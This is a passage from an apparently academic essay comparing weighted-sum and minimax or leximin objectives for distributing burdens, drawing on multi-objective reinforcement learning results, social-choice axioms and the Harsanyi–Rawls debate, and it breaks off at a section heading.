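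Whether any weights select Z has little to do with how good Z is for the worst-off person. If Z's two burdens could be any numbers strictly between 0 and 10, some weights would select Z, at least in a tie, exactly when its burdens added up to 10 or less. For example, any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 selects Z at (4, 4), but no weights select it at (5.1, 5.1), even though Z would still cut the highest burden almost in half.

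Giving the planner more options does not necessarily let a weighted sum match the maximum. Suppose the planner can choose any non-negative pair of burdens with $b_A^2 + b_B^2 = 100$. These pairs form a quarter-circle from (0, 10) to (10, 0), and all of them are Pareto-optimal. Minimizing the maximum selects the midpoint, where each resident bears about 7.1, but minimizing a weighted sum can select only the two ends. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes the same behaviour for any set of Pareto-optimal points that curves this way, and warns against weighted sums when nobody knows the set's shape in advance.

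Suppose the system has chosen (0, 10), and a planner gradually raises B's weight in the hope of a compromise. The allocation stays the same until B's weight passes one half, when the whole burden shifts from B to A.

A weighted maximum does not have this limitation. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible) with several rewards at once. They analyse Tchebycheff scalarization, a rule that measures how far each reward falls short of its best achievable level, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest product. They prove that varying the positive weights reaches every Pareto-optimal policy. In the siting example, each resident's best achievable burden is 0, so the shortfalls equal the burdens. With weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the weighted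 maxima are 1 for X, 9 for Y and 5.4 for Z, so the rule selects X. Swapping the weights selects Y, and equal weights select Z.

The weighted maximum can also select an option when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. If a fourth site had burdens of (6, 2), the plain maximum would rank it equal to Z, although it is better for B and no worse for A. Z would then be only *weakly* Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for everybody. Qiu and colleagues show that this can happen only when several options tie for the lowest score.

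### When suitable weights exist

Weights can't reach Z because the planner has no option between X and Y. If an option with burdens of (5, 5) existed, it would tie with X and Y under equal weights. Weights can reach every Pareto-optimal option when the set of available burdens is convex.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the exact condition for every weakly Pareto-optimal option to minimise some weighted sum. The condition is that the set of all burden combinations the planner can achieve, together with all worse combinations, is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This holds whenever the set of possible decisions is convex and each person's burden is a convex function of the decision, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points.

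A minimax option is always weakly Pareto-optimal, because an option that was better for everybody would have a lower peak. In a convex problem, then, some weights must select it. The minimax duality theorem identifies them. Suppose the set $D$ of possible decisions is convex and compact (for decisions described by finitely many numbers, this means that $D$ is bounded and includes its own boundary). Suppose also that each burden $b_i(x)$ is a continuous, convex function of the decision $x$. Then

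$$\min_{x \in D}\, \max_{w \in \Delta} \sum_i w_i b_i(x) \;=\; \max_{w \in \Delta}\, \min_{x \in D} \sum_i w_i b_i(x).$$

On the left, the planner chooses first and the opponent then picks the most damaging weights, so the left side is the lowest achievable peak burden. On the right, the opponent chooses the weights first and the planner then minimises the resulting sum. The right side never exceeds the left, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest entry. In the siting example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 5, which the opponent achieves with equal weights. By the theorem, the two sides are equal in convex problems.

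This result is a special case of Maurice Sion's generalisation of John von Neumann's minimax theorem for games. The textbook *Principles of Quantum Communication Theory* (2020) sets out Sion's conditions. Both sets must be convex, but only one has to be compact. The function must be quasi-convex in the variable that the planner minimises over, meaning that the decisions scoring below any given threshold form a convex set. It must be quasi-concave in the other variable, meaning that the values scoring above any given threshold form a convex set. It must also meet mild continuity conditions.

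Quasi-convexity is weaker than convexity, so a designer who relies on it has to check the weighted sums as well as the individual burdens. Suppose A bears $\sqrt{t}$ and B bears $\sqrt{1-t}$ for a setting $t$ between 0 and 1. Each burden is quasi-convex, but their weighted sums are not. The possible burdens again form a quarter-circle, so every weighted sum is smallest at $t=0$ or $t=1$, while the minimax setting is $t=1/2$. Convex burdens don't have this problem because the sum of convex functions is convex.

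*An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (2025) states the same kind of result in terms of a saddle point, which here is a decision $x^*$ and weights $w^*$ such that neither the planner nor the opponent could do better by changing only their own choice. Since the planner cannot do better, $x^*$ minimises the sum weighted by $w^*$. The opponent cannot do better either, so $w^*$ puts weight only on people who bear the peak burden, as moving weight to anyone else would lower the score.

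For a worked example, suppose a planner sets $t$ between 0 and 1, and the burdens are

$$b_A = t^2, \qquad b_B = 4(1-t)^2.$$

Raising $t$ hurts A and helps B, so the peak is lowest where the two burdens are equal. This requires $t = 2(1-t)$, which gives $t = 2/3$ and burdens of 4/9 each. To find the weights, set the derivative of $w t^2 + (1-w)\,4(1-t)^2$ to zero:

$$2wt = 8(1-w)(1-t).$$

Putting $t = 2/3$ into this equation gives $w = 2(1-w)$, so $w = 2/3$. A sum with weights of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B therefore has its minimum at the minimax point. An unweighted sum has its minimum at $t = 4/5$, where A bears 0.64 and B bears 0.16. The total there is 0.80, lower than the minimax total of 0.89, but the peak is higher, at 0.64 instead of 0.44.

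Now suppose B turns out to be more sensitive, so that the 4 in B's burden becomes a 9. The same steps give $t = 3/4$, burdens of 9/16 each, and weights of 3/4 and 1/4.

| B's burden | Minimax $t$ | Peak burden | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4(1-t)^2$ | 2/3 | 0.44 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| $9(1-t)^2$ | 3/4 | 0.56 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If the designer kept the old weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the sum would select $t = 9/11$. A would then bear 0.67, about 19 per cent more than the lowest achievable peak. The right weights exist in both problems, but a designer needs information about the solution to calculate them.

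The direction of the change also shows that these weights don't measure moral importance, so a designer who asked whose suffering mattered more would have no reason to choose them. B's correct weight has fallen from 1/3 to 1/4 even though B has become more sensitive. An unweighted sum already responds to B's greater sensitivity by shifting more of the burden to A, but it shifts too much, so A's weight has to rise to counteract this. At the minimax point, the ratio of the weights offsets the rates at which the two burdens change, so a small move in either direction no longer lowers the sum.

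Another difficulty is that anyone below the peak gets a weight of zero. If a third resident always bore less than the other two, the weighted sum would ignore that resident and might miss a chance to reduce their burden without adding to anyone else's. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, face this problem when minimising the error of the worst-served demographic group. They keep every group's weight above a small positive number so that the system doesn't ignore any group, but the objective can then fall slightly below the true worst-group error.

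### When the right weights leave a tie

Letting the planner draw lots makes the siting problem convex. If the planner chooses X with probability $q$ and Y otherwise, A's expected burden is $10(1-q)$ and B's is $10q$. An even lottery minimizes the peak expected burden by giving each resident 5, but one resident still bears 10 after the draw.

The duality theorem now applies, and both sides of the equation equal 5. The right weights are one half each, but with those weights X, Y and every lottery between them score 5. Any other weights make either X or Y the best choice. Minimizing the weighted sum therefore gives the correct value but does not identify the even lottery as the way to achieve it. This problem does not arise in the example with $t$, because the weighted sum there has a single lowest point.

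Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) show in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* how harmful such a tie can be. A system repeatedly chooses among three actions that give two parties rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), where higher is better. The fairest policy mixes the first two actions evenly, for an average of 1.5 each. Park and colleagues prove that the correct weights are again one half each, which give the actions scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 1. A standard learning algorithm that receives these weights can settle on choosing (3, 0) every time. The second party then gets nothing, whereas it would get 1 from the third action, which scores too low to be chosen.

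Their remedy is to add a small bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation. If $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, the system in their example chooses each of the two lopsided actions with probability

$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{-1/(2\alpha)}}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is about 38 per cent, and the system wastes nearly a quarter of its choices on (1, 1). At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is about 49.8 per cent. A small bonus therefore breaks the tie in favour of an almost even mixture, but by changing the objective, not the weights.

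The difficulty is common in reinforcement learning because a weighted sum never requires randomness. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that a fixed set of weights turns several rewards into one, and a problem with one reward always has an optimal policy that takes the same action whenever it is in the same situation. A minimax objective may have no optimal policy of this kind. Qiu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random, but can miss some when policies must be deterministic.

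*ReLOAD* (2023) studies constrained learning, in which a system maximises one reward while keeping others above set thresholds. It uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can calculate the best weights, fix them, and then solve an ordinary single-reward problem. Fixed weights usually fail in this setting for the same reason, which is that the best policy may have to be random.

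Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a central area between them. From the centre it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the centre. Say that each moment in the centre is worth 1:

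- If one region is worth more than the other, the robot eventually stops visiting the less valuable one.
- If both regions are worth the same amount above 1, the robot enters one of them and stays there.
- If both are worth the same amount below 1, it returns to the centre at every other step, so it spends at most a quarter of its time in at least one region.
- If all three places are worth 1, every policy scores the same.

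Only the tie permits the right behaviour, and it permits every other behaviour too.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by letting the weights keep changing while the robot operates. A region's weight rises when the region has received too little attention and falls when it has received enough. They prove that, under mild conditions, the robot meets its targets in the long run with probability one and comes close to the best achievable performance on its main objective. The weights never settle on fixed values that the designer could reuse.

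A similar process can produce a fair lottery. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm in which a learner repeatedly picks the model with the lowest weighted error, and a "regulator" then raises the weights of groups with high errors. The output is a random choice among the models from all the rounds. If the siting options were models, the learner would switch between X and Y and never pick Z. The mixture would approach the even lottery, although no single round's weights select it.

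### What a single reward can express

Instead of weighting the burdens, a designer could invent a new reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this often doesn't help. They consider Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current situation, or state, and the action taken in it. A system adds up these rewards over time, counting later ones for less.

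Their theorem concerns problems with several Markovian rewards, for example one per subject, and a rule that ranks all policies by how much of each reward they can be expected to collect. Suppose that some single Markovian reward $R$ produces the same ranking in the same environment. Then there are fixed numbers $w_1, \dots, w_k$ such that the weighted sum

$$w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + \dots + w_k R_k$$

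also produces it. So if no weighted sum reproduces a ranking, no other Markovian reward can do so either.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of each reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state. If two policies give every subject the same expected total, the rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must too. Skalse and Abate show that a reward with this property must score policies the same way as a weighted sum of the subjects' rewards. They describe the theorem as an analogue of a result by Harsanyi about combining individual preferences.

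The siting example with lotteries shows why the maximum fails this test. X and Y both have a peak of 10, so the weights on A and B would have to be equal to tie them. But equal weights also tie the even lottery with X and Y, even though its peak expected burden is only 5. Skalse and Abate conclude that no single Markovian reward reproduces the maximin ranking unless one of the rewards is the lowest under every policy, which in terms of burdens means that the same subject is worst off whatever the system does.

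The exception should be slightly wider than this. Suppose A's expected burden can be any number $t$ from 0.5 to 3, and B's is always $2t - 1$. B is worse off when $t$ is above 1, and A is worse off when $t$ is below 1, so neither is always worst off. But both burdens rise with $t$, so ranking policies by A's burden alone gives the same order as ranking by the maximum. This exception will rarely matter, since it requires that the subjects' interests never conflict.

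The theorem is about reproducing the whole ranking of policies, not just the best one. Skalse and Abate justify this standard by pointing out that learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. Weights that select the right optimum can still rank other policies wrongly. In the first version of the example with $t$, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 correctly select $t = 2/3$. The burdens are (0.25, 1) at $t = 0.5$ and (0.81, 0.04) at $t = 0.9$. The maximum is lower at 0.9, but the weighted sum is lower at 0.5 (0.50, against 0.55 at 0.9). An algorithm that stopped early could therefore settle on $t = 0.5$, which has the worse peak.

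The task is much easier if only the best policy matters. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy that doesn't change over time is optimal under some reward. For instance, a reward of 1 for choosing Z and 0 for anything else makes a system choose Z. But the designer must already know that Z is the answer. This method still cannot single out the even lottery, because whenever a random mixture is optimal under a Markovian reward, each action in it is also optimal.

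The theorem also does not prevent a system from minimising a maximum. A designer could set the reward for each site to minus its peak burden, which gives −10 for X, −10 for Y and −6 for Z, so the system would choose Z. The even lottery also gets −10, because one resident will bear 10 whichever site is drawn. Maximising this reward therefore minimises the average *realised* peak, whereas the ranking in the theorem compares the subjects' *expected* burdens. The first objective ranks Z above the even lottery, and the second ranks the lottery above Z.

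Rewarding each step by its peak also goes wrong when burdens build up over time. Suppose a noisy machine runs for two days beside one of two homes, imposes a burden of 10 a day on the resident there, and can be moved overnight. Without discounting, a reward of minus each day's peak totals −20 whether the machine moves or stays. The residents' total burdens are (10, 10) if it moves and (20, 0) if it stays. To distinguish these outcomes, the system needs a record of what each resident has already borne. The theorem compares only rewards defined on the same states, so it does not rule out adding such a record to the state. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do something similar by including the changing weights in what their robot observes.

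## What must one assume about welfare to accept each rule?

No fixed weights make the sum rank every set of burdens as the maximum does, so a designer has to choose between the two rules. Economists have clarified the choice by listing conditions that a ranking of options might have to meet and proving which rules meet them. Related theorems concern the burdens themselves, because each rule requires comparisons between people that the other does not.

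### Conditions that conflict

The plain sum, the maximum and leximin all meet two basic conditions. Anonymity requires (4, 6) and (6, 4) to tie, since they differ only in who bears which burden. Weak Pareto requires (3, 5) to beat (4, 6), since everyone's burden is lower. The rules disagree about three further conditions:

- *Strong Pareto*: lowering one person's burden without raising anyone else's makes an option better, so (9, 1) beats (9, 6).
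- *Continuity*: if every option in a sequence is at least as good as some fixed option, then so is the option that the sequence approaches. A tiny change in burdens therefore never reverses a clear ranking.
- *Hammond equity*, after the economist Peter Hammond: if a choice affects only two people, and one of them is worse off than the other under both options, that person's interest decides. So (8, 6) beats (9, 1).

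No ranking can satisfy Hammond equity, continuity and strong Pareto together. Hammond equity ranks (8.9, 6) above (9, 1), and does the same for (8.99, 6), (8.999, 6) and so on. These options approach (9, 6), so continuity implies that (9, 6) is at least as good as (9, 1). But strong Pareto ranks (9, 1) above (9, 6).

The sum violates Hammond equity because it ranks (9, 1), with a total burden of 10, above (8, 6), with a total of 14. A designer can soften this by applying the same continuous, increasing function to every burden before adding. With fourth powers, (8, 6) scores 5,392 and ranks above (9, 1), which scores 6,562. But (8.9, 6) scores about 7,570 and ranks below (9, 1). However steep the function is, the worse-off person's relief can be too small to outweigh the other person's loss.

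The maximum violates strong Pareto, since it ties (9, 1) with (9, 6). It also violates separability, the condition that people whom a choice doesn't affect should not change the ranking. It ranks (4, 6) above (7, 2), but ties the two if a third person bears 10 under both. If one person's burden is the highest under every option and no option changes it, the maximum ties all the options, whatever happens to everyone else. A sum satisfies separability because each burden enters it separately, which is also why it cannot reproduce the maximum's rankings.

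Leximin violates continuity. It compares the second-highest burdens only when the highest ones tie, so (9, 0) ranks above (9, 8), but (9.001, 0) ranks below it. An error of a thousandth in measuring the highest burden can therefore outweigh a difference of 8 in the other one.

| Condition | Sum of burdens or transformed burdens | Maximum | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
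| Weak Pareto | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong Pareto | Yes | No | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hammond equity | No | Ties allowed | Yes |

The maximum satisfies only a weak form of Hammond equity. It never ranks the option that the worse-off person prefers below the other, but it can rank the two equally when a third person has a higher burden. A standard theorem gives a converse for the first column when there are three or more people. Any ranking that meets anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability is a sum of transformed burdens.

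### Does minimax ignore everyone but the worst-off?

Critics correctly object that plain minimax gives no weight to helping anyone except the person with the highest burden. A designer can meet this objection by switching to leximin, which counts every improvement that makes nobody worse off. If one patient's burden stays at 10 whatever a hospital does, leximin compares the hospital's options by the highest burden among the other patients.

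An objective that gives each option a single real-valued score cannot reproduce the leximin ranking when burdens can be any real numbers. For every positive number t, the score would have to place (t, 0) below (t, t), and both below every option with a higher peak. The scores of (t, 0) and (t, t) would therefore bound a separate interval for each t, and none of these intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more positive real numbers than rational numbers.

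If burdens are whole numbers, a single score can reproduce the leximin ranking exactly. For two subjects, the score is the sum of $3^{b_i}$, with lower being better, so (6, 6) at 1,458 ranks above (7, 0) at 2,188. For $n$ subjects, $n+1$ can replace the 3. With a thousand subjects and burdens of up to 10, however, scores reach about $10^{30}$, and ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen digits, would lose the small differences that break ties. Comparing the burdens directly, from the highest down, avoids this problem.

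Leximin does not answer the objection that large gains to many people should sometimes justify a small loss to the worst-off person. That objection applies to Hammond equity itself, which is more demanding than its two-person form suggests. Suppose one person bears a burden of 10 and a thousand others bear 1 each. A step that lowers the first person's burden by 0.001 and raises one other person's from 1 to 8 is acceptable under Hammond equity, because the first person is worse off either way and nobody else is affected. After a thousand such steps, one for each of the others, the first person bears 9 and everyone else bears 8. By transitivity, a reduction of 1 for one person has outweighed an increase of 7 for each of a thousand others.

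Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved that a planner who can compare people's welfare levels and settles every two-person conflict by leximin must settle all conflicts that way. His proof assumes that people's welfare can take any pattern, and that the ranking of two options depends only on those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, show that leximin is the only rule that satisfies this independence condition, anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity, which they call "extremist equity". Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017), in *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities*, find that combining Hammond's principle with the requirement that more utility for someone makes society better off leaves only leximin.

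### What must be comparable between people

These examples all assume that a burden of 6 for one person is worse than a burden of 4 for another, and that both people's burdens are measured in the same units. These assumptions are not trivial, and neither rule needs both. Suppose option M has burdens (4, 6) and option N has burdens (7, 2).

| Scale | M | N | Lower sum | Lower maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
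| As recorded | (4, 6) | (7, 2) | N (9 against 10) | M (6 against 7) |
| Subject 1's burdens reduced by 3 | (1, 6) | (4, 2) | N (6 against 7) | N (4 against 6) |
| Everyone's burdens squared | (16, 36) | (49, 4) | M (52 against 53) | M (36 against 49) |

Subtracting 3 from all of subject 1's burden scores doesn't change which option has the lower sum, because both totals fall by 3. It does change which option has the lower maximum, because the maximum depends on who is worse off than whom. If nobody knows how one person's zero compares with another's, as can happen when a system learns rewards from people's choices, there is no definite way to tell which option has the lower maximum.

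Squaring every burden keeps them in the same order, so the maximum still picks the same option. But squaring widens the gaps between high burdens more than the gaps between low ones, and the sum depends on those gaps. The sum therefore needs comparable differences, meaning that a planner can tell whether one person's gain exceeds another's loss, while the maximum needs comparable levels of burden.

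If each person's scale has its own unit as well as its own zero, neither rule works, because changing one person's unit can change the result. Doubling subject 1's burdens switches the sum's choice to M, and doubling subject 2's switches the maximum's choice to N. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when a planner knows only how each person orders the options, independence and strong Pareto leave only dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. Amartya Sen observed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't help if the scales can't be compared between people. D'Aspremont and Gevers explain that independence allows the planner to use only information about the two options being compared. Each person then supplies two numbers, and changing that person's zero and unit can turn the pair into any other pair in the same order.

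d'Aspremont and Gevers use this approach to characterise both rules. Their first result assumes anonymity, strong Pareto, independence, and a ranking that stays the same when the planner shifts individual zeros or changes the common unit. Only the sum meets these conditions.

The two-person case has a short proof. Adding 1 to subject 1's burdens and subtracting 1 from subject 2's turns (4, 6) and (5, 5) into (5, 5) and (6, 4). If (4, 6) beat (5, 5), then (5, 5) would have to beat (6, 4), and (4, 6) would therefore beat (6, 4), which anonymity forbids. The same reasoning rules out the opposite ranking, so (4, 6) ties with (5, 5). Similarly, every option ties with an equal division of its total, and strong Pareto ranks the equal divisions. M ties with (5, 5) and N with (4.5, 4.5), so N wins.

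Their result for leximin keeps anonymity, strong Pareto and independence but allows only comparisons of levels, so the ranking must stay the same when the planner applies one increasing function to everybody's burdens. Such a function can turn the comparison of (9, 1) with (8, 6) into the comparison of (9, 1) with (3, 2), because it preserves only the order of the four numbers. The planner must therefore make the same choice whether the worse-off person stands to gain 1 or 6. Always ranking the two options as tied would violate strong Pareto, so in two-person conflicts the planner must always side with the worse-off person or always with the better-off one. If one also assumes separability, which extends this to larger groups, and a minimal equity condition, which excludes always favouring the best-off, only leximin remains. Sen gives a closely related derivation in *Welfare Inequalities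 and Rawlsian Axiomatics*.

Since the sum also satisfies separability and minimal equity, the two sets of axioms differ only in what they treat as comparable. d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that a rule can be chosen by asking which comparisons are easier to make, because a planner who can compare people at all can usually compare both levels and differences. When both comparisons are possible, the theorems don't determine which rule to use, and the designer has to defend Hammond equity or the sum's indifference to distribution on moral grounds.

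Sums of transformed burdens need still more information. If burdens are squared before they are added, M, with burdens (4, 6), has a lower total than N, with burdens (7, 2), at 52 to 53. If everybody's burden rises by 10, M becomes (14, 16) and N becomes (17, 12), and N now has the lower total, at 433 to 452. The same increase would not change which option is better under the plain sum or the maximum. A designer who squares burdens therefore needs a meaningful zero as well as comparable levels and differences.

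### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, tried to derive it from premises about risk. His theorem uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers assigned to outcomes so that a person always prefers the lottery with the highest expected number. Mongin (1994) states it as follows. Suppose that every individual has such a utility function $u_i$, that the planner has one too, called $u$, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then

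$$u = \sum_i a_i u_i + c$$

for some fixed numbers $a_i$ and $c$.

The siting example shows how the premises work together. Imagine another site, V, that gives each resident a burden of 5 for certain. An even lottery between X and Y also gives each resident an expected burden of 5. If the burdens are on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, both residents are indifferent between V and the lottery, so the planner must be too. The planner's score for the lottery is the average of the scores for X and Y. Anonymity makes those two scores equal, so V, X and Y all tie, as they do under the sum. They don't tie under the maximum, which gives V a score of 5 and X and Y scores of 10.

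A supporter of minimax has to reject one of the premises, and which one depends on when the rule measures burdens. Minimising the expected *realised* peak gives the planner a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, but it ranks Z above the lottery even though both residents would choose the lottery. Minimising the peak *expected* burden respects their preference, but it ranks the lottery above both of the lottery's possible outcomes, which is impossible for a rule that ranks options by expected score. Once the draw has selected X, the same rule would favour drawing again, unless the system takes into account that B has already had a fair chance.

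The theorem also does not determine the weights. Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. Strong Pareto makes them positive, but equal weights require anonymity and a common unit of welfare. Harsanyi held that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much is known about the individuals.

### A linear score for fairness and accuracy

*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (Kinney, 2025) applies Harsanyi's theorem to machine learning. A developer may care about several measures of accuracy and fairness, and for each one Kinney imagines a "myopic" agent who cares about that measure alone. He argues that if all of these agents are indifferent between two lotteries over the measures' values, the developer's overall score should rank the lotteries equally. The score also ranks lotteries by its expected value. Together, these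 two conditions imply that the score must be a weighted sum of utilities, one for each measure. Kinney leaves the weights and the shape of each utility function to moral and political debate, but he thinks the linear form should not be in dispute.

The premises do not mention addition, so the argument is not circular in form. But they rule out a worst-measure rule almost immediately. Suppose accuracy and fairness each score 0 or 1. One lottery gives an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and another gives an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0). Each measure has an expected score of 0.5 in both lotteries, so the indifference premise requires the overall score to rank the lotteries equally. Somebody who cares about the lower of the two scores will prefer the second lottery, because the first always leaves one measure at 0. They have no reason to accept the indifference premise, and treating its rejection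 as a drawback assumes what is in dispute.

Kinney notes that his argument would fail if the overall score had to match the agents' preference only when they all *strictly* prefer the same lottery. That concession seems unnecessary in his setting. Suppose all the agents are indifferent between two lotteries but the overall score ranks the first higher. Slightly improving the second for every agent makes them all strictly prefer it, but if the improvement is small enough, the overall score still ranks the first higher. Requiring agreement only with unanimous strict preferences is therefore enough to force the linear form, and the worst-measure rule conflicts with a weaker premise than the one Kinney defends.

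Kinney also considers an objection from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who hold that agreement matters only after the uncertainty has been resolved. Everyone may judge two lotteries equally good in advance even though only one risks leaving somebody very badly off. Kinney grants that this objection has significant force when the utilities represent real people's well-being, but replies that his myopic agents are hypothetical. That reply is weaker for fairness measures that summarise harms to people. In his illustration with COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal sentencing, the false negative rate is nearly 44 per cent for Black defendants and 29 per cent for everyone else. He defines the measure with an example in which a false negative is a person wrongly predicted to reoffend. So, on his own terms, the argument doesn't show that an objective must add up the burdens of individual subjects.

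Even for hypothetical agents, linearity is less restrictive than it appears, because it still allows the maximin rule. Kinney permits utilities that depend on several measures at once, so that one measure can matter more when another is low. The lower of the accuracy and fairness scores is such a utility. Giving it a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0 turns the "linear combination" into the maximin rule.

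### Behind the veil of ignorance

Harsanyi's other argument concerns what a person would choose without knowing whose life they would lead. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) treats a choice between two societies as a moral judgement if the chooser acts as though they had an equal chance, $1/n$, of occupying each of the $n$ positions. A chooser who maximises expected utility then prefers the society with the higher average utility. In the siting example, such a chooser expects a burden of 5 under X or Y and 6 under Z, so they reject Z.

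The chooser must also imagine having the other person's tastes. In Harsanyi's example, an observer should judge a fish-heavy diet for a student dormitory by how much the students like fish. Harsanyi thinks such comparisons between people are possible in principle because the same psychological laws govern everybody's preferences. An observer with another person's biology and life history would presumably have that person's utility function.

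John Rawls objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities reflect attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi answered that they measure how much people care about their goals, and that people accept poor odds when they want the prize very much. The dispute affects what Harsanyi's argument proves. If an observer's utilities fall with the square of the recorded burdens, the expected loss of utility is 50 for X and 36 for Z, so the observer chooses Z. The argument supports adding up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and a designer who adds up decibels or days in hospital needs a further reason to treat those numbers as such utilities.

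Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different conclusion. People in his "original position" choose principles for their society's institutions behind a veil of ignorance that hides their talents, wealth and social position. Rawls gives them no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy. He also supposes that they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure, and that other principles could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept. He argues that they would therefore judge each arrangement by its worst position and adopt the difference principle.

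Harsanyi illustrates maximin as a rule for individual choice with a New Yorker who has two job offers, one dull and badly paid in New York and one excellent in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which might crash. If the burdens are 100 for death, 10 for the dull job and 0 for the good one, the expected burden of going to Chicago is lower whenever the risk of a crash is below one in ten. Under maximin, the New Yorker must take the New York job unless the risk is exactly zero. Harsanyi calls this jump at zero a failure of continuity, by which he means continuity in probabilities. The maximum is still continuous in the burdens.

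Rawls would respond that his parties have no probabilities to use, but Harsanyi argues that they cannot avoid them. Someone who chooses between $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses reveals that they think the outcome they bet on is at least as likely as the other. Harsanyi adds that following maximin amounts to treating the worst possibility in any given case as nearly certain. The worst position can change from one option to another, so the possibility treated as nearly certain can change too. In the siting example, no fixed probabilities of being A or B would lead anyone to choose Z. A maximin chooser therefore rejects the expected-utility axioms, rather than simply applying them with mistakenly pessimistic probabilities.

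Rawls (1974) replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". He gave reasons for the fairness standard that do not depend on the decision rule. This weakens the Chicago example, since a person can reject extreme caution in their own life and still give priority to the worst-off in society.

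Harsanyi's other examples concern fairness directly. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. A is otherwise healthy, while B has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle gives the drug to B, who is less fortunate. This follows only if B would be worse off than A whoever received it. Suppose both patients are 40, A would live to 80 if treated, and only length of life counts. If A gets the drug, A lives to 80 and B to 40. If B gets it, A lives to 40 and B to perhaps 40.5. The shorter life is 40 years either way, so maximin is indifferent and leximin chooses A. But if B's illness lowers the value of his life by the equivalent of five years, B's life is worth 35 years without the drug and 35.5 with it. B is then worse off than A in both cases, so maximin and leximin both choose B.

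A second example has no such gap. A society can spend an indivisible surplus on teaching advanced mathematics to a gifted person who longs to learn it, or on training that would slightly help someone with a severe intellectual disability. If the second person is worse off than the first either way, the difference principle requires funding the training, even if many people had to give up higher education to pay for it.

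Rawls defended this priority by appealing to Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource they have no prior claim to does not use them as a means. If it did, he argued, giving absolute priority to a small need over a great one would wrong the person with the great need even more.

Both rules have trouble with saving for the future. If later generations will be richer, the difference principle forbids the present generation from saving for them, and Rawls avoids this only by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. The mathematician Frank Ramsey calculated in 1928 that maximizing the sum can require a country to save more than half its income. Harsanyi avoids that conclusion by arguing that later generations would benefit less from extra wealth than Ramsey's utility functions imply.

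Rawls answers the medical and educational cases, as Harsanyi quotes him, by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not govern how doctors treat patients. Harsanyi asks what number of people could separate micro from macro, and observes that a health service faces the same choice as the doctor, but for hundreds of thousands of patients. This reply is strong if "macro" refers to the number of people affected, but Rawls is concerned with the basic structure of society, such as its constitution, property law and tax system. A ward's rules for allocating antibiotics lie outside that structure however many patients they cover, although the funding of a national health service is harder to exclude.

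Rawls's use of primary goods instead of welfare makes levels easier to compare, because an outsider can observe a person's income without knowing how much they enjoy it. It also means that a terminal illness does not by itself place a patient among the worst-off. These restrictions protect the difference principle from several of Harsanyi's examples, but they also limit how far a system designer can rely on Rawls. An algorithm that minimises the largest predicted harm to a patient or loan applicant applies the rule to small-scale decisions and usually measures welfare, both of which Rawls set aside.

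*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the result a standoff. It finds the case for maximin uncompelling, but also finds that simple addition is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise. Harsanyi accepts that maximin can serve as a practical approximation in work on optimal taxation, because it needs less detailed comparison of different people's utilities.

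## How is a model trained to reduce the worst burden, and what does it gain?

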